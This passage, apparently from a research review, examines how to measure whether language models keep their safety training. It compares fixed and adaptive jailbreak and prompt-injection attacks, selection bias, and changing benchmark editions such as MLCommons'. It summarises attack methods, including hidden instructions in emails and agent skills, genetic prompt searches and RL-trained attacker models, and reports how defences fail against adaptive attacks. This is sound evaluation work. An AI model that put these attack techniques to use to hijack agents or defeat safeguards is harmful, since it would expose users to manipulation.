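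$$1.96\,s\sqrt{2/r}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With $s=4$, that is 11 points for one run each, 8 for two and 6 for three.

The table applies this rule to some of the published differences. O-LoRA, a method in Bach's comparison, trains each new task in directions that do not overlap with those of earlier tasks. DeepAlign, a method in Zhang's comparison, trains the model to return to a refusal even after the first few words of a harmful answer. SafeTune mixes safety examples into the customer's data, as SafeInstr does.

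| Comparison | ASRs | Runs each | Difference needed | Exceeds noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning and LoRA, 100 examples (Guo and colleagues) | 75.4% and 2.4% | 2 | 8 | yes |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and DER, maths (Alssum and colleagues) | 66.0% and 0.5% | 1 | 11 | yes |
| SafeLoRA and DER, maths with 10% harmful data (Alssum and colleagues) | 24.4% and 2.3% | 1 | 11 | yes |
| SafeLoRA and ordinary fine-tuning, sentiment with 10% harmful data (Alssum and colleagues) | 72.4% and 78.3% | 1 | 11 | no |
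| Lisa and DER, Mistral 7B (Alssum and colleagues) | 19.5% and 7.1% | 1 | 11 | barely |
| Lisa and DER, Llama 2 7B, maths with 10% harmful data (Alssum and colleagues) | 1.8% and 2.3% | 1 | 11 | no |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and median-gradient examples, HarmBench (Bach and colleagues) | 27.8% and 5.0% | 3 | 6 | yes |
| O-LoRA and median-gradient examples, HarmBench (Bach and colleagues) | 10.0% and 5.0% | 3 | 6 | no |
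| EWC and ordinary fine-tuning, HarmBench (Bach and colleagues) | 31.0% and 27.8% | 3 | 6 | no |
| DeepAlign and gradient projection, maths and harmful data (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5% and 0.0% | 1 | 11 | no |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and SafeTune, Qwen2.5 7B, code (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.0% and 22.0% | 1 | 11 | no |

On this evidence, the better methods work on the tests the researchers used, but their ranking is mostly undecided. Alssum and colleagues' claim that DER beats earlier methods holds for SafeLoRA. For Lisa, the claim is supported by results on one model. On another, Gemma 2B, Lisa had a lower ASR than DER (0.6% against 4.0%) but did much worse on maths.

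Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama 3.1 8B less safe, but the model's ASR on AdvBench was 40.2% with EWC, slightly below the 44.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. On HarmBench, it was slightly higher with EWC. Neither difference exceeds the noise, so the change in direction needs no explanation. The spreads for AdvBench are as large as 28 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the four training stages. Results for each stage and seed would allow a much more precise comparison of the methods at the same stage.

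SafeTune's 5-point improvement in ASR depends on which baseline is used. Zhang and colleagues give the ASR of Qwen2.5 7B after ordinary training on code as 27.0% in two places and as 21.8% in another, apparently for the same training. SafeTune's 22.0% is lower than the first figure but no improvement on the second.

One weakness of the 11-point rule is that its noise estimate comes from other models and datasets, and Fraser's figure comes from the case with the largest range. The rule is also too strict when both rates are close to zero, because they have little room to vary. In that case, a count of requests is more informative. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a difference of 0.3 points is one or two requests.

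Small differences can also be good evidence if they are consistent. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with four earlier methods on three models and three datasets. The five methods ranked in the same order in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even where adjacent methods differed by less than a point. If two methods were equal, the chance of one beating the other all nine times would be 1 in 512. But with noise of 4 points, even methods that truly differed by a point should sometimes swap places. Either the noise in this experiment was much smaller than in Fraser's or something else made the results unusually regular, and repeated training runs would show which.

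A difference that passes the test may still be an artefact, because repeated runs reveal random error but not a consistent mistake by the judge. Qwen3 8B's harmfulness rate rose 29 points after training on multiple-choice questions, which is well above the threshold. Ten more seeds might have confirmed the rise, because the judge could have kept counting single letters as harmful answers.

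## Fixed attacks compared with attacks that adapt to the model

Even with more training runs and a better judge, the attack may not be a fair test of both checkpoints. Most of the fine-tuning studies used plain harmful requests, which can't show whether a model has become easier to jailbreak. A tester can check that by sending both checkpoints the same jailbreak prompts, running the same automated search for prompts against each, or inviting attackers to try whatever they like.

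Much of the recent evidence on this choice concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) reads for its user. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions, so ASR measures resistance to hijacking rather than refusal. Tests of hijacking and tests of refusal have the same design problems.

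### What each design holds constant

| Design | Same for both checkpoints | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | requests, prompts, number of attempts, judge | the model's answers |
| Re-run procedure | requests, attack method, attacker model, budget, judge | the prompts that the attack finds |
| Open-ended attackers | goals, rules, judge | attackers, methods, effort, prompts |

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Each attack optimises a hidden instruction on a set of invented conversations and private data. The researchers then measure how often the attack works on conversations not used in the optimisation.

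*ASCENT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, also used this design. It ran four kinds of jailbreak separately against every fine-tuned model, with the same harmful goals, attack settings and judge.

Some attackers also learn. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model on 15 harmful requests, then testing it on 85 others, with eight sessions of five attempts at each request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training such an attacker from scratch against each combination of model and defence. Each target therefore faces a different attacker, although the starting model and training recipe are the same.

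Open-ended tests have little of this control. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The ASRs ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The 8,648 successes are about 3% of all attempts, so these rates appear to be shares of attempts and therefore not comparable with rates that count requests. Organisers can set the goals and rules of such a contest, but skilled people may still spend more time on one model than another.

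### How selecting prompts distorts a comparison

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model once each, and every request has a success probability of $p=0.1$. The model refuses about 900. The tester keeps those 900 to test whether later versions still refuse them, so the model's ASR on this test is 0% by construction. If the tester sends the 900 requests to the same model again, about 90 will get harmful answers, for an ASR of 10%. If the model had been trained in between, the tester would probably blame the training for this increase, even though it occurs without any training.

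The error can also go the other way. A tester who keeps the 100 requests that succeeded starts with an ASR of 100% and gets about 10% on the second test, which looks like a large gain in safety. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Collections of published jailbreaks are prone to it because people save the prompts that worked.

When $p$ varies between requests, the expected ASR on the second test is

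$$\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{1-\bar p}\ \text{ for refused requests, and }\ \frac{\overline{p^2}}{\bar p}\ \text{ for successful ones,}$$

where the bars again stand for averages over all requests. Stricter selection helps only if requests differ. With $p=0.1$ for every request, about 349 of the 1,000 survive ten attempts, and their ASR on the next attempt is still 10%. If half the requests have $p=0.2$ and the other half have $p=0$, the ASR on the second test is about 9% after one round of selection and 2% after ten, because most of the breakable requests have dropped out.

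If the earlier checkpoint is still available, the tester can easily fix this problem by using the first run only to choose the requests, then running new tests on both checkpoints.

In *Defense-as-Skill*, for example, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that load "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. An attacker program edited a harmless skill until a judge confirmed that the skill had made an agent do something harmful. The researchers kept only the 206 confirmed attacks. Held-out attacks from this collection, each run ten times against an agent with no defence, succeeded 48% of the time on one test set and 61% on the other.

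Chance explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers also used a different judge for the second stage, and the attacked model may have differed too. A human audit found that 12% of the successes reported by the first judge were mistakes, but that would only lower the rate to about 88%. Yang and colleagues used the second test of the undefended agent as the baseline for their defence. Comparing it with the original 100% would have credited the defence with stopping roughly half of the attacks, which failed even without it.

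### How prompts fitted to one model distort a comparison

ASR can fall sharply when a tester reuses prompts tuned on the earlier checkpoint, even if the later checkpoint is no safer. In an extreme invented example, a tester tries 50 candidate prompts for each request. Each prompt has a 5% chance of working on each checkpoint, and all these chances are independent. On the earlier checkpoint, at least one prompt works for $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, of requests. The tester saves one working prompt for each of these requests and sends it to the later checkpoint, where only 5% of the saved prompts work. A new search against the later checkpoint would again succeed on about 92% of requests.

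Two checkpoints of one model will share many weaknesses, so the real distortion should be smaller. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that attacks transferred unevenly between models in the competition. Attacks that people found on the most robust models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, but attacks found on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones.

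If the same holds between checkpoints, the value of old prompts depends on how robust a checkpoint they broke. Prompts that broke a robust earlier checkpoint should mostly still work on a weaker later one, so they can reveal a loss of safety. If the earlier checkpoint was weak, the prompts that broke it may fail on any moderately more robust one, and their failure gives little indication of how much more robust it is.

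Writing new prompts for each model does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker may have learned its methods on one family of models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, which used an attacker model trained against Anthropic's Claude models. The report warns that this calls for caution when comparing models. An attacker developed on the earlier checkpoint would bias a retention comparison in the same way.

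### Experiments that used both kinds of attack

Three groups tested the same defences with both fixed and adaptive attacks. Their comparison of models with and without a defence has the same form as a comparison of two checkpoints.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defences and its own, RETA, against five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. The table gives ASR on Qwen3-4B for RETA and the three published defences that did best against fixed attacks. PIGuard is a filter that classifies incoming text, MELON detects hijacking by comparing the agent's normal run with a hidden second run, and MetaSecAlign fine-tunes the model. RETA trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's task.

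| Defence | Fixed attacks, average | Fixed attacks, highest | Adaptive attacks, average | Adaptive attacks, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The four defences have average ASRs within one percentage point of each other under fixed attacks. Under adaptive attacks, they range from 3% to 34%, and PIGuard does no better than having no defence. Averaged over the seven published defences, the highest ASR rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was 11.5 points.

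These averages probably overstate the effect of adaptation. To save money, He, Wang and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. With no defence, the highest ASR was 11 points greater for adaptive attacks, so about half of the 20-point average rise may be unrelated to the defences. PIGuard's rise of 44 points is much too large to explain this way. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have given a cleaner comparison.

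*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak defence that keeps a library of security rules and adds or refines a rule each time a judge finds that an attack has succeeded. The paper compares it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with other defences, including Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a stored memory. The fixed test used jailbreak prompts computed in advance. The adaptive tests used two automated attacks, A and B below, which refined their prompts based on the defended model's answers, under a fixed query budget.

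| Defence | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attack A | Adaptive attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped two-thirds of the successful fixed prompts and almost none of attack A. The new defence did far better, but its figures are averages over a test during which it changed. It started with an empty library and learned rules from its failures as the test went on, so it gave little protection against the first requests.

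The researchers left two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of the fixed comparison because fixed attacks rarely worked on them even without a defence. Adaptive attacks reached success rates of 30% on GLM-5.2 and 28% on Kimi K3. Testing these models with the fixed prompts before and after further training would have shown low rates both times, even if the training had moderately weakened their resistance to attacks.

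Yang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of the three. After finishing their defence, they reran the original attacker program, this time letting it adapt to the defence. They kept the kinds of attack, generation settings, number of samples and three rounds of refinement the same.

| Test | No defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks (both test sets, weighted by size) | 55% | 11% | four-fifths |
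| Attacker program run again | 45% | 23% | half |

The defence works in both tests, but it looks much better against the saved attacks. The undefended agent had a higher ASR on the saved attacks because that collection contains only attacks that had worked once. The defence also helped more against some adaptive attacks than others. ASR fell from 43% to 8% for attacks on private data, but only from 53% to 43% for skills that misrepresent what they do.

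The attacks by Nasr and colleagues on 12 published defences support the same conclusion. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple attacks that needed no fine-tuning to raise ASR on protected open models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

It is less certain that the gap is as large in retention comparisons. Developers often design a defence against known attacks, which makes fixed prompts more likely to fail. A customer who fine-tunes a model on school mathematics is not training it to resist jailbreaks. Comparisons between successive commercial releases are more like the defence experiments, because developers train on known attacks between releases.

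When He, Wang and colleagues added machine-written attacks to a model's training data, its average ASR on fixed attacks outside the training set fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but its ASR on one of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Most of the machine-written attacks were variations on two templates, which may be why the model's resistance did not extend to more attacks.

### The case for keeping fixed attacks

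The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, so testing with only one attack can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked an older open model, Vicuna 7B, with 100 harmful requests. A genetic search, which combines and mutates successful prompts, had an ASR of 74% without safeguards and 3% when a guard classifier checked the prompts and answers. A different attack, in which an attacker model rewrites its own prompts, reached 19% against the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search budget.

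The attack that works better on one model may work worse on another. Le and colleagues found that attack A had a higher success rate than attack B on undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash (98% versus 50%), but a lower one on Kimi K3 (19% versus 28%).

Giving an attacker more freedom does not guarantee a higher success rate. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique, but its search evidently did not exploit it fully.

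Adaptive attacks are also harder to reproduce. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search several times against the same unprotected model and recorded which requests it broke. The results of two runs had a correlation of only 0.62. At that correlation, if both runs break 74 of the 100 requests, about 15 requests are broken in one run but not the other. The ASRs of two runs could therefore differ by 7 points without any change in the model. Repeating fixed prompts at temperature zero would produce far fewer changes, and the tester could apply the McNemar test directly to the results.

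Another objection to adaptive attacks is that they can take many more runs than fixed ones. In the study by He, Wang and colleagues, one of the search attacks could run the agent up to 200 times for each case, while a fixed prompt needs one run. Using that attack on all 420 cases could take up to 84,000 runs for a single defence. Testers who can't do that many runs use fewer cases, which increases sampling error. Human attackers may find things that programs miss, but Nasr and colleagues note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that people differ in ability.

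Attackers also improve over time, so ASR could rise because a tester used last year's attacker model on the earlier checkpoint and this year's on the later one. A fixed prompt set stays the same, which makes it convenient for minimum standards such as FAR.AI's.

Damianakis and Psounis take the opposing view, arguing that as models become more resistant, a fixed benchmark increasingly measures how stale its own prompts are. They quote a similar warning from one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which the company reports its safety tests. Both sides have a point, but the objections to adaptive attacks are mostly about precision and cost, while fixed ones may measure the wrong thing. The greater precision of a fixed set doesn't help if the later model has learned how to respond to those particular prompts.

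### What follows if every rate is a lower bound

For both kinds of attack, the measured ASR is only a lower bound on the worst case. Let $A$ be the success rate of the best attack that the threat model allows, and $a \le A$ the rate that the tester measures. Suppose $a$ falls from 10% to 5% between two checkpoints. This shows only that $A$ was at least 10% before and is at least 5% now, so $A$ could have risen from 30% to 60%.

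Taken strictly, the argument also undermines evidence of lost safety. If measured ASR rises from 2% to 40%, the best attacker's success rate on the later checkpoint is at least 40%, but it might already have been 60% on the earlier one. So the bounds alone can't show whether $A$ rose or fell.

To conclude more, the tester has to assume something about the attack. Let $c=a/A$ be the share of the best attacker's success that the tester's attack achieves. Then

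$$\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}=\frac{a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{before}}}{c_{\text{after}}}.$$

If $c$ stays the same, a halved measured ASR means that the true risk has also halved. In the example, $c$ falls from 1/3 to 1/12, so the attack is a quarter as effective relative to the best attack as it was before. A retention comparison is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for believing that $c$ has not fallen.

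The results of Alotaibi and Ahmed show that it can. Without the guard classifier, the genetic search had an ASR of 74%, so $c$ was at least 0.74, since no attack can exceed 100%. With the classifier, the search had an ASR of 3% and another attack reached 19%, so $c$ was at most 0.16. Relative to the best attack, the search had become less than a quarter as effective, even though the researchers ran it afresh against the classifier. The exact factor is uncertain because 3% is only about three requests. Adding a classifier is a bigger change than most further training, but the example shows that repeating the same procedure doesn't guarantee a constant $c$.

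The argument has less force when the tester cares about a specific attacker instead of the best one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that strong attacks with full access to a model give an upper bound on its worst-case robustness, because a still better attacker may find weaknesses they miss. They also give a lower bound on its robustness against ordinary attackers, who have less access and should not do better. If the success rate of such an attack falls from 10% to 5% between two checkpoints, the tester can at least say that less capable attackers should succeed no more than 5% of the time on the later one.

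The success rate on fixed prompts measures how often someone who copies those prompts would succeed. An increase is a problem for a public service, regardless of what the best attacker could already do. The service is safer from people who copy prompts if the rate falls, but it may not be safer from attackers who adapt to the model.

Using several different attacks and counting a request as broken if any of them succeeds raises the lower bound, provided that all of them are run on both checkpoints. Damianakis and Psounis also recommend reporting coverage, the share of known attack techniques that work at least once. A higher ASR can accompany lower coverage. In a study they cite, a search that concentrated on what had already worked had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81. If many more techniques began to work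 on a later checkpoint but its ASR stayed the same, only the coverage figure would show the change.

### How far a re-run procedure meets both sides' objections

Re-running the attack on the later checkpoint removes the main fault of fixed prompts, because it can find weaknesses that the earlier checkpoint lacked. If the tester develops prompts on some requests and measures ASR on others, as Shi and colleagues do with conversations, re-running the attack also avoids the selection fault.

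Adaptive attacks are only partly reproducible. Other researchers can repeat the procedure if they have the attacker model, the settings and the budget, but they will get somewhat different prompts. Running the search several times per checkpoint reduces the noise. With the correlation of 0.62 that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured, the margin of error from repeating the search on the same 100 requests is about 7 points for one run per checkpoint and 4 points for three. But three runs triple the cost, which was already the strongest practical argument for fixed prompts.

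Using the same attacker model each time allows a fair comparison, but an attacker from two years ago may not use newer techniques. This method therefore also becomes outdated eventually, though more slowly than a fixed list of prompts. The solution is to run the newest attacker against both checkpoints instead of comparing its result with an old published figure. Google DeepMind can do this with the Gemini suite because it still has the past versions of the model. Outside researchers often can't, because a company may withdraw a model when it releases the next one.

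Developers can also train a model against the attacker that will later test it. Shi and colleagues used what they learned from their attacks to improve Gemini 2.5, partly by fine-tuning it on adversarial examples. After such training, a lower ASR under the same procedure may reflect resistance only to those particular attacks. To check for broader resistance, a tester would need at least one attack that the developers had not used in training.

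A higher ASR can also be ambiguous. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to hijack, and that a model can appear secure because it is bad at following any instructions, including the attacker's. A later release may therefore do worse under the same procedure because it has become more capable, even if it has lost none of its safety training. Users face the higher risk either way, but a developer who wants to know whether further training erased any safety training would need to measure capability separately.

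## Benchmarks that change their attacks between editions

A tester who can't re-run an attack on two releases of a model may compare their published benchmark scores instead. But benchmark makers sometimes replace their attacks between editions. If the two releases were tested on editions with different attacks, the difference in attack success rate (ASR) reflects the change in attacks as well as any change in the model.

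### Why a published suite ages

FAR.AI, which runs the *AI Security Leaderboard*, expects jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to work less well because companies patch the widely circulated ones, so it writes new versions that use the same techniques. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the ASRs that some older papers had reported for their attacks. This may be because newer models resist those attacks better, but the older papers also defined success differently and sometimes tuned their prompts to one model.

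Attackers also find new techniques. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) described attackers and defenders as evolving together. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but the testers still broke every system. A benchmark written at the start of those six months would miss the techniques invented during them.

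*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones collected from February to December 2023. When a detector was trained on the first month's prompts and left unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The jailbreaks changed gradually enough that a detector retrained every week on its own predictions still caught 99.7% of them.

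These figures describe a detector, so they don't show how quickly a model's ASR on an old suite becomes misleading. The timeline is also partly simulated, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 prompts on a sharing website, weighted by how many votes each prompt had or was gaining on a given day. The study is good evidence that the jailbreaks in circulation changed within months in 2023, but weaker evidence of how fast they changed.

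### Two models and two suites

To separate the two changes, a tester has to run both models on both suites. Here is an invented example.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 35% |
| New model | 12% | 25% |

The new model's attack success rate is 10 points lower than the old model's on the new suite and 2 points higher on the old suite. Someone who compares only the published scores, 10% for the old model on the old suite and 25% for the new model on the new suite, would wrongly conclude that the model has lost a lot of safety.

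Let $R(m,s)$ be the ASR of model $m$ on suite $s$. The naive change splits into a model part and a suite part:

$$R(\text{new},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{old})=\underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{model part: }25-35=-10}+\underbrace{R(\text{old},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{suite part: }35-10=+25}$$

The 15-point change can also be split by measuring the model part on the old suite (+2) and the suite part on the new model (+13). The two splits differ because switching suites raises the old model's ASR by 25 points but the new model's by only 13. Averaging them would give a model part of −4, which doesn't match the change between models on either suite, so it is better to report all four rates.

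With 200 requests in each test, and treating the results as independent, the sampling margin of error is about 6 points for the difference on the old suite and 9 points for the difference on the new one. The 2-point slip could easily be chance, while the 10-point improvement is just outside the margin.

The new suite is usually the better measure of current risk, because attackers can now use its techniques, which work better on both models. The old suite is still worth running because if an old attack starts working again, later training may have undone a fix.

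The improvement on the new suite would be doubtful if its makers had tuned their attacks on the old model, since prompts tend to work best on the model they were tuned on. Maple, Yucel and colleagues try to prevent this by not testing any model they used to build or tune attacks. They discovered too late that they had used one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, in this way, and they warn that its result may look worse than it should.

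The 35% is the hardest of the four rates to obtain, because the tester has to run an old model on attacks that may not have existed when it came out. Without that rate, the model part on the new suite could be anything from −75 to +25 points. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download, but an auditor of a withdrawn commercial model may be unable to obtain the rate. Saving the old model's answers also helps, because the tester can score them again if the judge changes between editions, but the tester can't use them to find out how the old model would have responded to new attacks.

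### How the MLCommons benchmark works

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has scored models on two editions of a jailbreak benchmark. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 in October 2025, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues described version 1.0 in October 2026. (Version 0.7, released in between, classified attacks by how they work and did not score any models.)

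Both editions test requests in pairs. A system first receives a harmful request in plain wording, then the same request rewritten as a jailbreak, and the same judge scores both answers. The headline result is the Resilience Gap:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

NVR, the non-violating rate, is the share of answers that the judge rates as safe. The gap therefore equals the ASR minus the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests. A positive gap means the attacks made unsafe answers more common.

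For version 1.0, the researchers ran about 12,000 public requests through 12 models. They kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely and ranked them by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 requests that were clear and easy to rewrite from the top 75 in each of 11 harm categories, for a total of 264. Every chosen request had drawn unsafe answers from at least 17% of the screening models, but in the actual test only 11.08% of answers to plain requests were unsafe. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, which also makes saved jailbreaks look weaker on a second test, but the tested models also differed from the screening models.

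The test covered three smaller open-weight systems (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five larger ones (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). The results count eleven attacks, as the researchers dropped a twelfth because of a limitation in the judge. Across all systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Both rates come from version 1.0, so the rise measures the effect of the attacks, not a change over time.

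Pairing plain and attacked requests is useful because similar ASRs can have different causes. For violent crimes, 1.56% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 16.67% under attack. For sexual content, the rates were 20.31% and 17.67%. Models nearly always refused plain requests about violent crime, and the attacks undid many of those refusals, whereas models were already giving unsafe answers about sexual content without any attack.

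However, the gap between a model's unsafe rates with and without attacks is, on its own, a poor measure of how well the model keeps its safety training. Suppose further training raises the unsafe rate from 5% to 20% on plain requests and from 25% to 30% under attack. The gap halves from 20 points to 10, which looks like better resilience, although the model has become less safe on both tests. Fine-tuning that mainly weakens refusals of plain requests could easily have this effect.

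### Systems that look safer under attack

Three of the larger systems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave unsafe answers less often under attack than to plain requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet tell which is right:

- The system may fail to understand a disguised request and give a harmless answer by accident.
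- The judge may fail to decode a disguised answer and pass it as safe.
- The system may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse, whatever the request inside it.
- The system may really be robust to these attacks.

A system that refuses jailbreaks because of their form, perhaps after training on known attacks, may still comply when the form is unfamiliar. To test whether the jailbreak's form or the harmful request triggers refusals, researchers could, for example, put harmless requests into the same jailbreaks and see whether the system still refuses.

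The choice of models for tuning may also have affected the results. The researchers tuned their attack settings on three models, including Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are later models from the same developers. If those developers had trained against the weaknesses of their earlier models, attacks tuned on the earlier models would tend to fail on the newer ones. This doesn't explain the result for Kimi K2.6, and nobody has tested it for the other two.

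Averaging can also produce a negative gap. On average, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and attacks using structured formats 32.8%, while four other kinds ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. A hypothetical system might answer 10% of plain requests unsafely. If three of the eleven attacks raise this rate to 25%, and the other eight confuse the system so much that it falls to 3%, the average under attack is 9% and the gap is −1 point. An attacker who uses one of those three will still succeed two and a half times as often as someone who simply asks.

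Small gaps may also be partly noise. Each system answered 264 plain requests, so at the average rate the margin of error on its baseline alone is almost 4 points, which is larger than the 3.3-point gap for gpt-oss 120B.

The judge adds more uncertainty. On 859 human-labelled answers to jailbreaks, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report about that share as unsafe even if every answer were safe, and the reported rates were only 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. Its error rates there are unknown and may differ between plain and attacked requests. More false alarms under attack would widen the measured gap, while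 more missed unsafe answers would narrow it.

### Comparing gaps across editions

The average gap fell from 19.81 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading this drop as progress in safety, because almost everything else changed between the versions.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Plain requests | 1,200 | 264 |
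| Unsafe answers, plain requests | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe answers, under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Average gap | 19.81 points | 7.57 points |
| Systems with a negative gap | 0 | 3 |
| Unsafe answers the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

The choice of systems alone has a large effect on the average gap. In version 1.0, the three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the average for version 0.5. Given the overall average, the five larger systems must have averaged about zero. If there had been equal numbers of smaller and larger systems with the same two averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points. The researchers had selected ten systems, but lost two when the company hosting them changed which models it offered.

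Each edition subtracts its own baseline, which accounts for how often a system answers the plain requests unsafely. The gap still depends on how strong the attacks are, so gaps from editions with different attacks may not be comparable. Goel and colleagues found that most of their attacks cut at least one system's share of safe answers by more than 30 points, and that all but one also made at least one system safer. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for that edition, nevertheless reports that no system had a better overall score under attack. Goel and colleagues conclude that the results depend critically on which attacks the benchmark includes.

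The published results fill two cells of the two-by-two table, old systems on the old suite and new systems on the new suite. Outsiders can't check whether any system appears in both editions, because MLCommons withheld the names in version 0.5. The next edition, version 1.1, will use another judge, more attacks and requests from a private collection. If MLCommons also runs it on the eight systems from version 1.0, whose parameters are public, readers can see how much of any change in results comes from the suite.

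### What secrecy protects and what it costs

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret because publishing them would help people misuse models, and because developers could train on them and raise their scores without making their models safer in general. It also withholds the models and instructions that make up the judge, so that nobody can tune a system to get better scores from it. Authorised auditors can see the material under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

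Keeping the attack prompts secret slows a suite from becoming outdated but doesn't prevent it, because the attacks in version 1.0 come from published papers and other people's reports. Developers can train against those techniques without seeing the exact prompts. If a developer also trained on the plain requests, which are already public, the baseline would fall and the gap between it and the success rate under attack might widen, making the attacks look more powerful than they are.

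Responsible disclosure also makes an attack suite less useful for later tests. Goel and colleagues described their attacks privately to the owners of the systems they tested, and FAR.AI gave AI companies an unredacted report so that they could improve their safeguards. This is good for users, but the companies' next models may resist those attacks only because the companies were told about them. A tester who reuses the suite should therefore record which developers have seen it and when.

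For comparisons of how well models keep their safety training, the main drawback of secrecy is that only the benchmark's owner can supply a missing result. An outsider who has kept an old open-weight model can't run the secret suite on it. Secrecy also limits which models the owner can test, because sending prompts to a company's own service reveals them to that company. This was one reason version 1.0 included only open-weight systems.

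### Two ways to renew a suite

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose prompts can be renewed automatically. The researchers start with 200 harmful requests and run existing automated attacks on four small open models, the "development models", to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts. A selection program picks 500 of these, for example those that worked on the most development models, and the researchers send the same 500 to every model they evaluate. To renew the benchmark, they rerun the process with different random choices, and can add new attacks or development models.

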